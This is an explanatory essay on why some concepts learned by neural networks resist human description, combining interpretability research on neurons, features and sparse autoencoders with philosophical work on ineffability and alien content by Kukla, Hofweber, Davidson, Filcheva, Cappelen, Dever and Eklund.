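# Why some concepts learned by neural networks resist human explanation

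## What it means to explain a concept inside a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Engineers choose the program's general structure and a training procedure, which adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The resulting program may translate languages, play Go or write code, but its makers can read every weight and still not know how it works. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. Researchers look for patterns inside a network that represent something, such as a curve in a picture or the name of a city, and try to describe in words what each pattern represents. They often succeed, but sometimes they cannot tell what a pattern represents even though the network clearly uses it. Researchers disagree about why this happens. People may lack the right word,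 idea or instrument, or the pattern may be one that no human could ever describe.

### From an input to activations

Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module carries information from one position in the text to another, so that the numbers for "bank" can come to reflect an earlier "river". A second block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both blocks add their results to the running list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, therefore write the numbers at layer ℓ as the starting numbers plus everything that the blocks have added up to that point:

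h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

The model uses the last of these lists to compute a probability for each possible next token. The intermediate numbers a network computes are its activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

A neuron here is one unit inside an MLP. It takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and passes the sum through a simple function, which in the original design replaces negative values with zero. It then adds a fixed pattern to the running list in proportion to the result. To understand a neuron, we need to know which inputs make it fire and what it adds when it does.

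A single neuron does not always stand for one thing. In *Zoom In*, a study of the image classifier InceptionV1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed a more general unit, the direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of neurons. Suppose a layer had only two neurons, and the direction (0.6, 0.8) stood for "this text is in French". If the activations are (3, 4), the strength of the French feature is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If they are (4, −3), the strength is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0, so the feature is absent even though both activations are far from zero.

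The strong form of this idea, the linear representation hypothesis, is that all concepts are best represented by directions, so that any set of activations is roughly a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since some features lie along curved surfaces or spread over several interacting groups of directions. A feature is any pattern in the activations, such as a neuron, a direction or a curved surface, that researchers treat as one unit of information. Researchers have found a single direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request. They can treat it as a feature, but the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

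### Why some features count as concepts

Researchers call a feature a concept when it seems to carry the same information wherever it appears. Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" identifiable across contexts, and add that it need not have a natural description in human terms. A model concept is a distinction that a trained network represents and uses, whether or not anyone has a word for it. A human concept is one that people can already think and talk about.

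Researchers differ on what counts as a concept. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the chess program AlphaZero for ideas that human players lack. They require a concept to be a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task, minimal, and transferable to another learner. If that learner had to be a person, the definition would rule out concepts that people can never learn. The team first tested transfer on another AI system, which leaves open the hardest question, whether such concepts exist.

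### What an explanation has to do

Barez and colleagues describe an ideal case. A neuron is strongly active whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and when researchers raise or lower its activity by hand, the model's output shifts towards or away from things to do with blue. Explaining this neuron means naming the distinction it responds to ("blue"), predicting when it will be active, and describing how it affects the output. An explanation can succeed at one of these and fail at another more easily than one might expect.

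A common tool for prediction is the probe, a small classifier trained to identify some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun, from the network's activations alone. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. A probe needs labelled examples to learn from, so it can find only distinctions that people have already drawn.

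To measure a feature's effect on the output, researchers change the feature while the network is running, for instance by setting it to zero or strengthening it, and record what happens. In the two-neuron example, adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the activations raises the strength of the French feature by 2. If the output then shifts into French, the feature has some effect on the output. None of this requires a name for the feature, so identification (locating a feature, detecting it reliably and measuring its effects) can succeed even when interpretation (saying in human concepts what it represents) fails.

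The curve detectors in InceptionV1, neurons that respond to curved edges at a particular angle, show how much evidence a good explanation takes. Olah and colleagues generated images that activate these neurons as strongly as possible, and got curves. They checked which photographs activate the neurons, tested them on artificial curves, and rotated the photographs until one detector stopped responding and the next one started. They found a procedure for detecting curves in the weights and confirmed that later neurons use the detectors to recognize circles and spirals. Finally, they set the weights of a fresh copy by hand, based on their explanation, and its behavior closely matched the original's. Even so, they do not rule out that the neurons also respond to something else in rare cases.

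Curves are an easy case because anyone might have guessed that a vision system would detect them. Other neurons in the same network puzzled the researchers at first. These neurons turned out to respond to small patches of an image with fine detail on one side and smooth, blurry texture on the other, a pattern that helps locate the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. The pattern had no name, so the researchers called the neurons "high-low frequency detectors". A reader new to the idea can still understand it from a one-sentence description.

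A description of the inputs that activate a neuron can miss what the neuron does to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, that pushes the output towards the name "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. This effect is simple to describe, but the inputs that activate the neuron seem unrelated, and an automatically generated description of them does not mention John.

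### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several things that have nothing obvious in common. The textbook example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues looked for a hidden common factor and found none. The neuron seemed to respond to whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Such neurons make a network hard to interpret because, when a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, there are twenty-five possible relations between those meanings for a single connection.

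The usual explanation for why a neuron takes part in many unrelated features is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Two neurons leave room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature has to overlap with the others. With thousands of neurons, a great many directions can be nearly at right angles, so the overlap does little harm, but each neuron then contributes to many features.

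Researchers responded by building sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a dictionary entry and try to name it. Many entries are far easier to name than single neurons, and intervening on some of them changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. But the autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct activations accurately from few entries, so an entry need not have a meaning, and Barez and colleagues warn that many may be illusory or have no causal role.

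In 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that descriptions in terms of MLP neurons can be as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) concluded that neurons in language models are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable". Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata re-examined the textbook evidence, including the cat-and-car neuron, and argued that researchers, Cammarata among them, had misread it. Cammarata attributes the muddled neurons in InceptionV1 to faults in its architecture, which weak tools made look worse. With ordinary architectural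 improvements and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the larger thesis as a working hypothesis, and it may not hold for every kind of network. Still, at least part of what many researchers long took for a deep tangle seems to have come from how they studied these neurons.

### Words, concepts and detection

Colour shows that having a word, having a concept and being able to detect a difference are not the same. Russian has no single basic word for blue, so speakers must choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, showed twenty shades of blue to speakers of Russian and of English. When asked to sort the shades into light blue and dark blue, the English speakers put the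 boundary almost exactly where the Russian speakers divided *goluboy* from *siniy*. The English speakers had a usable concept of the distinction even though they lacked basic words for it, and they could express it with an adjective.

The participants also saw three squares at a time and had to pick which of the lower two matched the one on top. Both groups were right about 96% of the time. In many of these trials, the two shades were on the same side of the boundary. Participants could see the difference between them even though neither language has a basic word for it and most people presumably have no standing concept of it.

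The extra word's effect on perception is less certain. In the 2007 experiment, Russian speakers were about 124 milliseconds faster on difficult comparisons when the two shades had different Russian names, but the advantage disappeared when they had to rehearse strings of digits at the same time. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, repeated the task and found no such advantage, although Russian speakers did draw a sharper boundary between the two blues. Martinovic, Delov and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition does not automatically influence perception*, then recorded Russian speakers' brain activity and found no reliable sign that the two words affect early visual responses. The newer results weaken the claim that a word changes what people see, but the distinction between word, concept and detection still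 holds and is, if anything, clearer.

Researchers who can detect a feature in a neural network every time it occurs are like someone who can tell two unnamed shades apart. They could name the feature and still not know what it represents.

### Two overlapping sets

Much of this debate relies on a picture from Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. In a keynote reported in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), Kim described two overlapping spaces, one for what humans can represent and one for what machines can. In the notation that Kim and others use, H is the set of human concepts and M is the set of machine concepts. M∩H contains the concepts both have, H−M those only humans have, and M−H those only machines have.

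Kim's standard example from M−H is move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators found the move very strange, and AlphaGo won the game. In a later talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) allowed that players might explain the move in hindsight, in pages of detail, but said that they do not know how to generalise it. The example is suggestive but a little weak as evidence, because people saw only a surprising move and inferred that a reusable concept lay behind it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) says only that AlphaGo "may have had" such a concept.

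Kim also warns against treating M and H as the same set. For years researchers explained image classifiers with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to a decision. In 2018 Kim and colleagues scrambled a trained network's weights, which made its predictions random, and the resulting maps were almost indistinguishable from the originals. People had been finding meaning in maps that contained almost no information about the network. Hewitt and colleagues extend the warning to the overlap between M and H. They discuss the "sentiment neuron", a single unit OpenAI found in 2017 that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. They expect that what it tracks differs from human sentiment in systematic ways that nobody has yet worked out.

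One weakness of the diagram is that it doesn't separate words from concepts. Kim introduced the circles as "vocabularies and concepts that could be described using these vocabularies", and illustrated them with the Korean word *jeong*, an affection somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and grows only with time. An English speaker gets the gist from that description, but Kim thinks truly understanding the word would also require knowing a good deal about Korean culture. High-low frequency detectors were outside everyone's vocabulary until a few researchers combined two familiar ideas. Move 37 may be harder to explain than either. M−H is also broader than what some researchers call alien concepts, which are only those model concepts that matter to the computation and cannot be effectively translated into human terms.

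When researchers find no explanation for a feature, there may be no word for what it represents, or nobody may have had the idea yet. The feature might also represent something that no sentence could express, or it might be an artefact of the tool that found it.

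## Philosophers' grades of what cannot be said

Philosophers call something ineffable when nobody can put it into words. Most of their writing on the subject concerns God, mystical experience or art, and it often groups very different cases together. A toddler cannot say that interest rates have risen, an adult who has lost their voice cannot say it aloud, and there may be truths about the universe that no human being could ever state. André Kukla tried to separate such cases in *Ineffability and Philosophy* (2005). He grades them by how strong the claim of ineffability is (who cannot say the thing, and in which languages) and sorts them into types by what prevents it from being said.

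### From one language to every possible language

The lowest grade is weak ineffability, where a particular language cannot state some fact. For example, a small arithmetical language might have names for 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and signs for plus and minus. Its speakers can write "5 − 7", but they have no name for the answer. They could state it if they added negative numbers to the language, so a fact is weakly ineffable only relative to a particular language.

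Kukla's examples are a young child, whose language cannot express much of what adults say, and people blind from birth, whose language supposedly cannot represent colours. Kukla also cites the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf's claim that Hopi, a Native American language, has no tenses. Sharfstein (2006), in a review also titled *Ineffability and Philosophy*, notes that scholars have refuted the extreme form of Whorf's ideas. The example of blindness is doubtful too. One blind man Sharfstein cites explained "dazzle" as making something "so bright that you can't see for a second". Such a speaker lacks the experience, and Sharfstein thinks this kind of partial ineffability is completely ordinary. People who have eaten a mango understand each other when they use the word, but no description can convey the taste to someone who hasn't.

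Human ineffability is much stronger than weak ineffability. A fact is humanly ineffable if no language that people could ever use, including those not yet invented, would express it. Learning Hopi or coining a word can therefore overcome weak ineffability but not human ineffability. A fact is nomologically ineffable if no speaker that the laws of nature allow could state it, including the most intelligent possible alien. Logical ineffability is the strongest grade, where no logically possible language could express the fact. Kukla also recognises a weaker version of this last grade, which brings the count to four or five.

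Kukla, whom Sharfstein quotes, concludes that it is rational to believe in "weak human ineffabilities", while the nomological grade and everything above it are "merely speculative possibilities". Even the case for their possibility is thin. Kukla examines the known attempts to show that the higher grades are incoherent, finds that these attempts fail, and takes this as grounds for "a weak presumption" that the higher grades are possible.

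The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025) argues that people can extend their language to express anything they can think, including the insights that mystics often say they cannot put into words. Anyone who has a thought can identify it, for instance as the main thing they were thinking about at noon, and then stipulate that "Xyzzies" means exactly that. So whatever is ineffable for humans must also be unthinkable for them. The argument seems right, but the new word may be useless to everyone else, because a listener who has never had the thought learns only that "Xyzzies" stands for whatever the speaker was thinking at noon.

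### What goes wrong: five types

The standard type in Kukla's list is unrepresentability, which means that the language has no sentence that represents the fact. Examples include the missing negative numbers and whatever mystics claim to have seen.

In three further types, a suitable sentence exists, but something else stops the speaker from uttering it. The first is unabducibility. Abduction is the reasoning by which people come up with hypotheses, and a hypothesis is unabducible for people if their way of generating ideas will never lead them to it, even though they have all the words it needs. Even a theory made entirely of familiar concepts could be unabducible. The second is unselectability, where the speaker is unable to choose the sentence as the thing to say, for example because their mind veers away from it each time it comes up. The third is unexecutability, where the speaker chooses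 the sentence but cannot produce it. For example, a sentence a trillion words long would take longer than a human lifetime to say.

New words do little to help with these three types, but someone who thinks differently might suggest the unabducible hypothesis, and a more compact notation might shorten the unexecutable sentence. Each type also has its own grades. For example, a hypothesis may be unabducible for one tired student, for all human beings, or for any thinker that the laws of physics allow.

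The last type, unreportability, covers cases where reporting something makes the report false. For example, nobody can truthfully announce "I am saying nothing". This probably should not count as ineffability, because the sentence expresses the situation well and a bystander could describe the silent person in much the same words.

### Are some facts beyond human thought?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called a mind epistemically bounded if there are hypotheses it cannot entertain, and he and the linguist Noam Chomsky both held that human minds are bounded in this way. Thomas Hofweber, in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, makes the idea precise by asking whether there are any facts that people cannot, in principle, represent in either thought or language.

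Much of the philosophical work on ineffability consists of ruling out easy examples. Nobody could state the exact distance between every pair of the roughly 10²⁴ grains of sand on Earth in a lifetime, but we can state the distance for any given pair, and with unlimited time and memory we could state them all. Hofweber calls such facts de facto ineffable and sets them aside. Facts also don't count as ineffable just because they are unknown. Nobody will ever find out whether the number of *Tyrannosaurus rex* that ever lived was odd or even, but both answers are easy to say. People who say that they can't tell a friend how happy they are can in fact describe the happiness ("extremely happy") and only fail to make the friend feel it. Silvia Jonas also sets aside trivial cases in a 2016 book on ineffability. According to Yadav's 2017 review of the book, *Ineffability and its Metaphysics*, Jonas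 keeps those where there seems to be "something meaningful and important lurking behind the linguistic barrier".

To find out what would count as ineffable, Hofweber asks whether an alien who knew a fact we don't, and who also spoke perfect English, could tell it to us. If we only lack a name for some distant object, the alien can supply one, and we can use it just as we use "Socrates", a name we also got from others. Similarly, the alien could give us the predicate "is wallereanesfsa" for an unfamiliar property. We might then be able to state the fact, though Hofweber grants that we might not understand what we had stated. But if the alien could also give us a name *t* for a whole fact, we could state any fact by saying "*t* is true", and the question would become trivial. Hofweber therefore allows names from the alien for objects but not for facts.

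Most simple sentences attach a property to an object, as in "the window is broken". "The window broke because the ball hit it" joins two whole sentences, and it isn't clear how any plain subject–predicate sentence could do the same job. If describing the world takes more than one structure, it would be surprising if human languages happened to have every structure needed. Facts that require a missing structure would be structurally ineffable for us, meaning that we could not state them even with help from an alien whose language had it.

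Hofweber ranks an analogy with animals first among the arguments for believing in such facts. In an essay on OUPblog, *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis*, Hofweber points out that a squirrel cannot represent the fact that there is an economic crisis in Greece, or even ask whether there is one, even if it lives on a window sill of the unemployment office in Athens. Hofweber then imagines aliens or gods who stand to us as we stand to the squirrel. They could give examples of facts that are beyond us, though we could not. The argument doesn't require such beings to exist, because the facts would be there whether or not anyone could state them. It might happen that no facts are beyond us, but Hofweber thinks that this would be luck and that we shouldn't count on it.

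The analogy is weaker if squirrels have no concepts at all. They might then differ from us simply in lacking language, and there may be no further step of the same kind beyond language. Hofweber considers this worry for honeybees and replies that a bee still cannot carry some information that we can, and that aliens could likewise carry information that we cannot. His reply shows how a further step could exist but gives little reason to expect one, since a creature that can combine concepts without limit may already be able to form any thought.

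Another of Hofweber's arguments, which does not depend on animals, starts from the difference between what the facts are and what human brains can represent. Evolution shaped those brains to deal with medium-sized, fairly stable objects, some of which people needed to eat and others to avoid. If what we can represent matched the facts exactly, the match would need an explanation, and it is hard to see one other than that reality somehow depends on our minds.

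### Why nobody would notice the gap

If facts of this kind exist, they are very well hidden. Nobody comes across something that plainly fits no human concept, and scientists don't keep reaching questions whose answers they can tell are unthinkable. Some limited minds would notice their limits easily. In *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, Hofweber (2016) imagines a creature that can represent only what English expresses with words beginning with "b", and so would run into its limits all the time. Speakers of the small arithmetical language would also run into theirs as soon as somebody wrote "5 − 7".

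Hofweber's explanation is a comparison with the integers, the positive and negative whole numbers together with zero:

… −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 …

An imaginary community lives in a world that consists of the integers and all the other fractions, but its language has only names for the integers and signs for addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its people can state the answer to any calculation they can pose, such as 8 − 10, because the integers are closed under these operations, meaning that adding, subtracting or multiplying integers always yields another integer. They would naturally conclude that only integers exist. Infinitely many fractions lie between 0 and 1, but no expression in their language refers to any of them. If they also had a name for ½, they could reach 2½ (2 + ½) and ¼ (½ × ½), but not ⅓. With division they could reach every fraction. Mathematicians call the integers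 with these three operations a sub-algebra of the fractions, which is a smaller system that is itself closed.

The sub-algebra hypothesis is that the facts we can represent are related to all the facts as the integers are related to all the numbers. In the second part of the essay, published on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), Hofweber suggests that causes and explanations play the role of the arithmetical operations. If we can represent an event, we can also represent its cause, and if we can represent a fact, we can also represent what explains it. Scientific inquiry mostly follows these links from one fact to another, so it would never take us beyond the facts we can state. We would find no unfinished sentences or unanswerable questions to show us where those facts end. Hofweber concludes that ineffable facts would make no difference to why the car won't start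 or what killed the dinosaurs, and would matter only for claims about reality as a whole. A person who finds it obvious that everything is material might be like a member of the number community who finds it obvious that everything is an integer.

The comparison works partly because Hofweber keeps the community's language very simple. Hofweber says in a footnote to *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* that the language has no variables, so its speakers cannot ask "which number, doubled, gives 1?" Human beings can ask such questions. A community that could ask this one would find no answer among the integers. It might accept that there is no such number, or it might introduce a new kind of number, as mathematicians have repeatedly done. Human thought may be closed in the way Hofweber describes, but people have more ways of noticing the limits of their thought than the comparison allows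 for.

We would see no gaps whether the hypothesis were true or nothing were ineffable, so their absence is not evidence for or against ineffable facts. All the support for such facts has to come from arguments like the one about the squirrel.

### Davidson: could we recognise a language that we can never translate?

Donald Davidson attacked the idea of thoughts wholly foreign to us in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974). A conceptual scheme is a way of organising experience that one culture or species is supposed to have and another to lack. Davidson ties schemes to languages, so two groups can have different schemes only if nobody can translate between their languages. Suppose some creatures make noises and we could never translate any part of them. One might still call the noises a language on the grounds that the creatures use them to say things that are largely true, in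 terms we can't grasp.

Davidson replies that we have no idea of truth that would let us say this. The logician Alfred Tarski had set out what a theory of truth for a language must deliver. For each sentence of the language it must yield a statement like this one:

"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The words after "if and only if" translate the German sentence into our own language. We could not complete even one of these statements for a language that we could never translate. Davidson argues that calling its sentences true separates the word "true" from everything that gives it its meaning.

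Davidson considers the case where we can translate most of a language but not all of it. To interpret strangers, we have to work out what they mean and what they believe at the same time, and we can only begin by assuming that they are right about most things by our standards. If some of their sentences still make no sense to us, the strangers might be expressing a concept that we lack, or they might just hold some odd beliefs, and Davidson sees no principled way to decide between the two. He also observes that Whorf, who thought that Hopi and English could not be matched up, used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean.

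One common reply to Davidson's argument is that it shows only what we could recognise, and a language might exist that we never recognise. Thomas Nagel imagined people who never develop mentally beyond the age of nine and so could not represent Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem, a case retold in Filcheva's *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations* (2017). If one of them came up with Davidson's argument, it would seem to show, falsely, that there was nothing to know beyond their language. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have since replied to Davidson as well.

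How much the argument rules out also depends on what we are translating into. If Davidson means English as it is now, the argument proves too much, because English once had no way to say that electrons have spin, and the first physicists to say it were certainly speaking a language. If we may add any words that English speakers could learn, the argument does not count against weak ineffability. The stronger half of the argument rules out a language full of truths of which we could never understand a word, but not a few humanly ineffable facts that speakers state in a language we otherwise translate well. Davidson can say only that we would never have firm grounds for believing that the sentences stating those facts are both true and beyond us.

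### Hofweber's second thoughts

Hofweber ends up rejecting his own case for ineffable facts. The squirrel argument assumes that facts exist whether or not anybody has words for them, and Hofweber doubts this because of how we talk about facts and about what people say. If a manager needs an assistant, it follows that the manager needs something, even if there is no particular person whom the manager needs. Here "something" generalises over the expressions we could put in its place, rather than picking out an object. Similarly, if Mary said that it was raining, it follows that Mary said something, but this may not imply that there is a thing, a proposition, that she said. Hofweber calls the view that talk about propositions and facts always works this way internalism.

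If internalism is right, then "everything is effable", said about facts, amounts to an endless list with one entry for each sentence of our own language:

(that p₁ is effable) and (that p₂ is effable) and (that p₃ is effable) and …

Each entry is true because we have the sentence it mentions. But a language has only as many sentences as there are counting numbers, and there are more real numbers than that, so most facts of the form "*r* is a real number" seem to have no sentence of their own. Hofweber deals with this by letting sentences contain variables that can stand for any object, so that "*x* is a real number" covers every case. On this view, the aliens cannot represent more facts than we can, even if their technology is better.

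Hofweber concedes that this can look like a trick, and many readers will feel that the aliens still know something we don't. He answers that nobody can say what that is without going back to the picture of facts as things. He thinks the correctness of that picture is a largely empirical question about how people use phrases like "that it was raining", and linguists and philosophers have not settled it. His argument concerns what people could state in principle, with unlimited time and a name for every object, so it gives no reason to think that any actual language already has the words a speaker needs.

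### Filcheva: could a truth have a form that we cannot represent?

Krasimira Filcheva argues against structural ineffability in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, a doctoral dissertation written under Hofweber. Filcheva considers the modest claim that there could be truths whose form is beyond us, even if none actually exist, and argues that it contradicts itself. Filcheva starts from the assumption that a truth about the world has to be about something, then asks what these truths would be about.

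Truths that aliens grasp and we can't might still be about familiar kinds of things, such as objects, properties and events. Suppose the aliens write down one of these truths for us as "E∗∗∗B", where "E" names a physical object and the asterisks mark the structure we can't grasp. We can at least infer that there is something that is a physical object. Logicians call this step existential generalisation, and Filcheva argues that we understand it only as a step from sentences that ascribe a property to a thing or a relation to several things. If the step is legitimate, then "E∗∗∗B" must have one of these two forms, both of which we already understand.

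Filcheva argues against the suggestion that "E∗∗∗B" has an unfamiliar form on top of a familiar one. The extra structure would have to connect familiar parts, such as two states of affairs. Connecting them means relating them, and relating things is a form we already have. If we had no idea which relation it was, we would be missing a piece of content, as somebody might lack the concept of causation, but the sentence's form would still be familiar.

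The other possibility is that the alien truths are about something, X, that fits none of our categories. If anyone could say something true about X in subject–predicate form, X would be an object or a property, and those are familiar categories. If nobody could, X would not be a "thing" even in the broadest sense of the word, which covers numbers, events and smells. In that case, the claim that these truths are about something contradicts itself, because it calls X a thing while implying that the word cannot apply.

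This argument is stronger than Davidson's in one respect, because it does not depend on whether we could recognise the aliens as speakers. Its weak point is the step from "we understand this inference only for familiar forms" to "the sentence must have a familiar form". An opponent could say that the inference is also valid for other forms and that we understand it incompletely. Filcheva answers that the forms a rule applies to are part of what the rule means, but someone who takes alien forms seriously has little reason to accept that. Filcheva also admits that the argument may prove too much. By the same reasoning, "because" would merely name a relation between two states of affairs and would not be a structure in its own right, yet it was Hofweber's main evidence that describing the world takes more than one structure.

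Even if Filcheva's argument succeeds, it leaves out mathematical facts, facts about what is merely possible, and the structures that words like "and" and "all" contribute. More importantly, it does not address missing content: there could still be properties or relations that no human mind could grasp, and facts that involve them. Hofweber's friendly alien could give us names for these, and we could use the names in ordinary sentences. If that counts as expressing the facts, then Filcheva's argument and the borrowed names together leave very little that humans cannot express. But no human would understand these true sentences, so it seems odd to say that nothing is beyond us.

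A later chapter of the dissertation argues against ineffable truths of every kind. Filcheva reasons that reality is a single whole, that it must therefore have one unified description, and that truths which aliens could state but we could not would break this unity. The argument does not obviously show that we could give the unified description, since the aliens might have it and we might have only a part. Filcheva does accept that one aspect of reality is ineffable, the reason anything exists at all, but holds that what we might grasp there is a non-conceptual insight and not a truth.

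None of this counts against weak ineffability. Davidson, Hofweber and Filcheva all argue about what lies beyond every language that people could use, and each can agree that a particular language, at a particular time, lacks the words for many facts. Their arguments also don't rule out unabducible hypotheses or unexecutable sentences, because in those cases the language already has the resources to express them.

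## How the content of AI systems could differ from ours

Some philosophers have begun to ask the same questions about existing AI systems as about these imaginary aliens. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2024) consider whether an AI system's outputs could mean something that no human sentence means. The content of a sentence, map or picture is what it conveys, rather than the sounds or marks that convey it, so "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" have the same content. Cappelen and Dever call content alien if humans do not or cannot express it.

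The earlier book *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) argues that the aliens of philosophy and science fiction have never been very alien. Philosophers either assumed that aliens would have beliefs, desires and reasons as we do, or concluded, as Davidson did, that creatures too unlike us could not have a language at all. AI systems are harder to classify, because people build them for human purposes but they may work quite differently from a human mind.

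### From an unnamed disease to outputs that are neither true nor false

Many AI systems are useful only if their contents are the same as ours. For example, when people ask an image classifier whether a photograph shows a duck or a goose, the output "duck" has to mean duck. But people also use AI to look for things they don't yet have words for. Cappelen and Dever imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody can work out why. Researchers give a data-mining system all the data they have, including medical records, weather data, crime reports, social media posts and GPS traces of traffic. The system identifies one crucial factor, which it finds in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent spell of high pressure.

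The factor might be something familiar, such as a known parasite that thrives in certain weather. It might also be a disease that has no name because nobody has detected it. Cappelen and Dever call this second possibility "relatively innocuous", since doctors know what diseases are and could name a new one once they found it. They are more troubled by the possibility that the factor cuts across "disease", "violence" and all our other categories, so that people would struggle even to say what sort of thing it was. In that case, no English phrase would pick out the factor, however long and complicated.

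Even so, we would know that the output sorts things into those that have the factor and those that don't, just as "is malignant" sorts tumours. Logicians group expressions into categories by the job they do in a sentence. A name like "Lucie" picks out an object, and a predicate like "is tall" attributes a property to it. Whatever the factor is, the system's word for it would be a predicate, and Cappelen and Dever think this gives us a place to start.

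In the next example, engineers build a system that makes maps and let it redesign its own methods in search of better ones. Even an ordinary map lacks much of the structure of a sentence. The system might go on to use projections that people find increasingly unnatural, combine distances in time and political relations with distances in space, and use symbols whose meaning depends on all the other symbols on the map. People might eventually be unable to translate the result, or even to recognise it as a map.

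Cappelen and Dever's last possibility is that the outputs of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, have no truth conditions (circumstances in which they would be true), even though they look like English sentences. They might instead express a constraint on probabilities or a rule for updating a running record. A simple human equivalent is "treat rain as twice as likely as snow", which a listener can follow or ignore but which isn't true or false. If GPT-3's outputs were like this in some way that people couldn't work out, their grammar wouldn't help people interpret them. Cappelen and Dever stress that when a credit-scoring program prints "Lucie is high risk", the output doesn't automatically mean that Lucie is high risk, because the form of the words doesn't determine their content.

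These are thought experiments, and they show at most that alien content is possible. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever add evidence from a real network. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write short descriptions of hundreds of thousands of neurons in an older language model, GPT-2 XL. One neuron seemed to respond to expressions of certainty, such as "beyond a shadow of a doubt", but it also responded to "police". Another, neuron 25:20, was tentatively described as "truth, skin, or sun". Cappelen and Dever allow that this may be a slightly odd combination of human concepts, which anyone could put together, but they suggest it may also be a sign of content that no human has. They rightly warn against reading too much into such results, since a poor description can equally come from a poor method of describing neurons.

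Interpretability researchers often ask what a neuron detects. In doing so, they assume that its content works like a predicate, which applies to some inputs and not to others. This approach could lead them to the cause that cuts across our categories, but it would probably miss content organised like the strange maps, which doesn't work like a predicate.

### Grue, and why Eklund does not call it alien

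In *AI and Alien Languages*, Matti Eklund, a philosopher at Uppsala University, sorts these examples differently. Eklund groups the unnamed disease with the cause that cuts across our categories, because our language lacks only a predicate for each. The other two groups are expressions that belong to unfamiliar logical categories, and representations without truth conditions.

Eklund's model for the missing predicate is "grue", which Nelson Goodman invented for a puzzle about learning from experience. The definition depends on some future date. If we choose the start of 2030, it reads:

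An object is grue if and only if it is green and somebody observes it before 2030, or it is blue and nobody observes it before 2030.

An emerald on display in a museum today is green, so it is also grue. A blue sapphire that miners first see in 2031 is grue too, but a green emerald that they first see that year is not.

Suppose, as in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a text from the University of Notre Dame, that people have examined a thousand emeralds and found all of them green. It seems reasonable to conclude that all emeralds are green. But all thousand are also grue, so by the same reasoning all emeralds are grue, and an emerald first seen in 2031 will be blue rather than green. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the lesson is that we can learn from past cases only if we distinguish "projectible" predicates, which we may extend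 to new cases, from the rest.

To us, "grue" looks like a combination of two colours and a date. Eklund shares the intuition that grueness itself, and not only our definition of it, consists in being one thing or another. Goodman's puzzle makes this hard to prove. Suppose a community has grown up with "grue" and with "bleen", which covers blue things observed before 2030 and green things not observed by then. Its members would have to define our word "green" as "grue and observed before 2030, or bleen and not observed before 2030", so to them green would be the colour whose definition includes a date.

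Eklund doesn't count a language with such words as alien. "This stone is grue" has the same structure as "this stone is green", with one predicate in place of another. An alien language, in Eklund's sense, must differ from familiar languages in the structure of its meanings, by having different kinds of expression or different ways of combining them. In a conference handout, *Three Kinds of Alienness* (2024), Eklund gives an example from logic. Propositional logic treats "Socrates is wise" as a single unit, p, and can only negate it or join it to other units with words like "and". Predicate logic divides the sentence into a name and a predicate and adds expressions for "all" and "some". Because propositional logic lacks these kinds of expression, predicate logic is alien relative to it. A language is alien without qualification if it is alien relative to every language we know.

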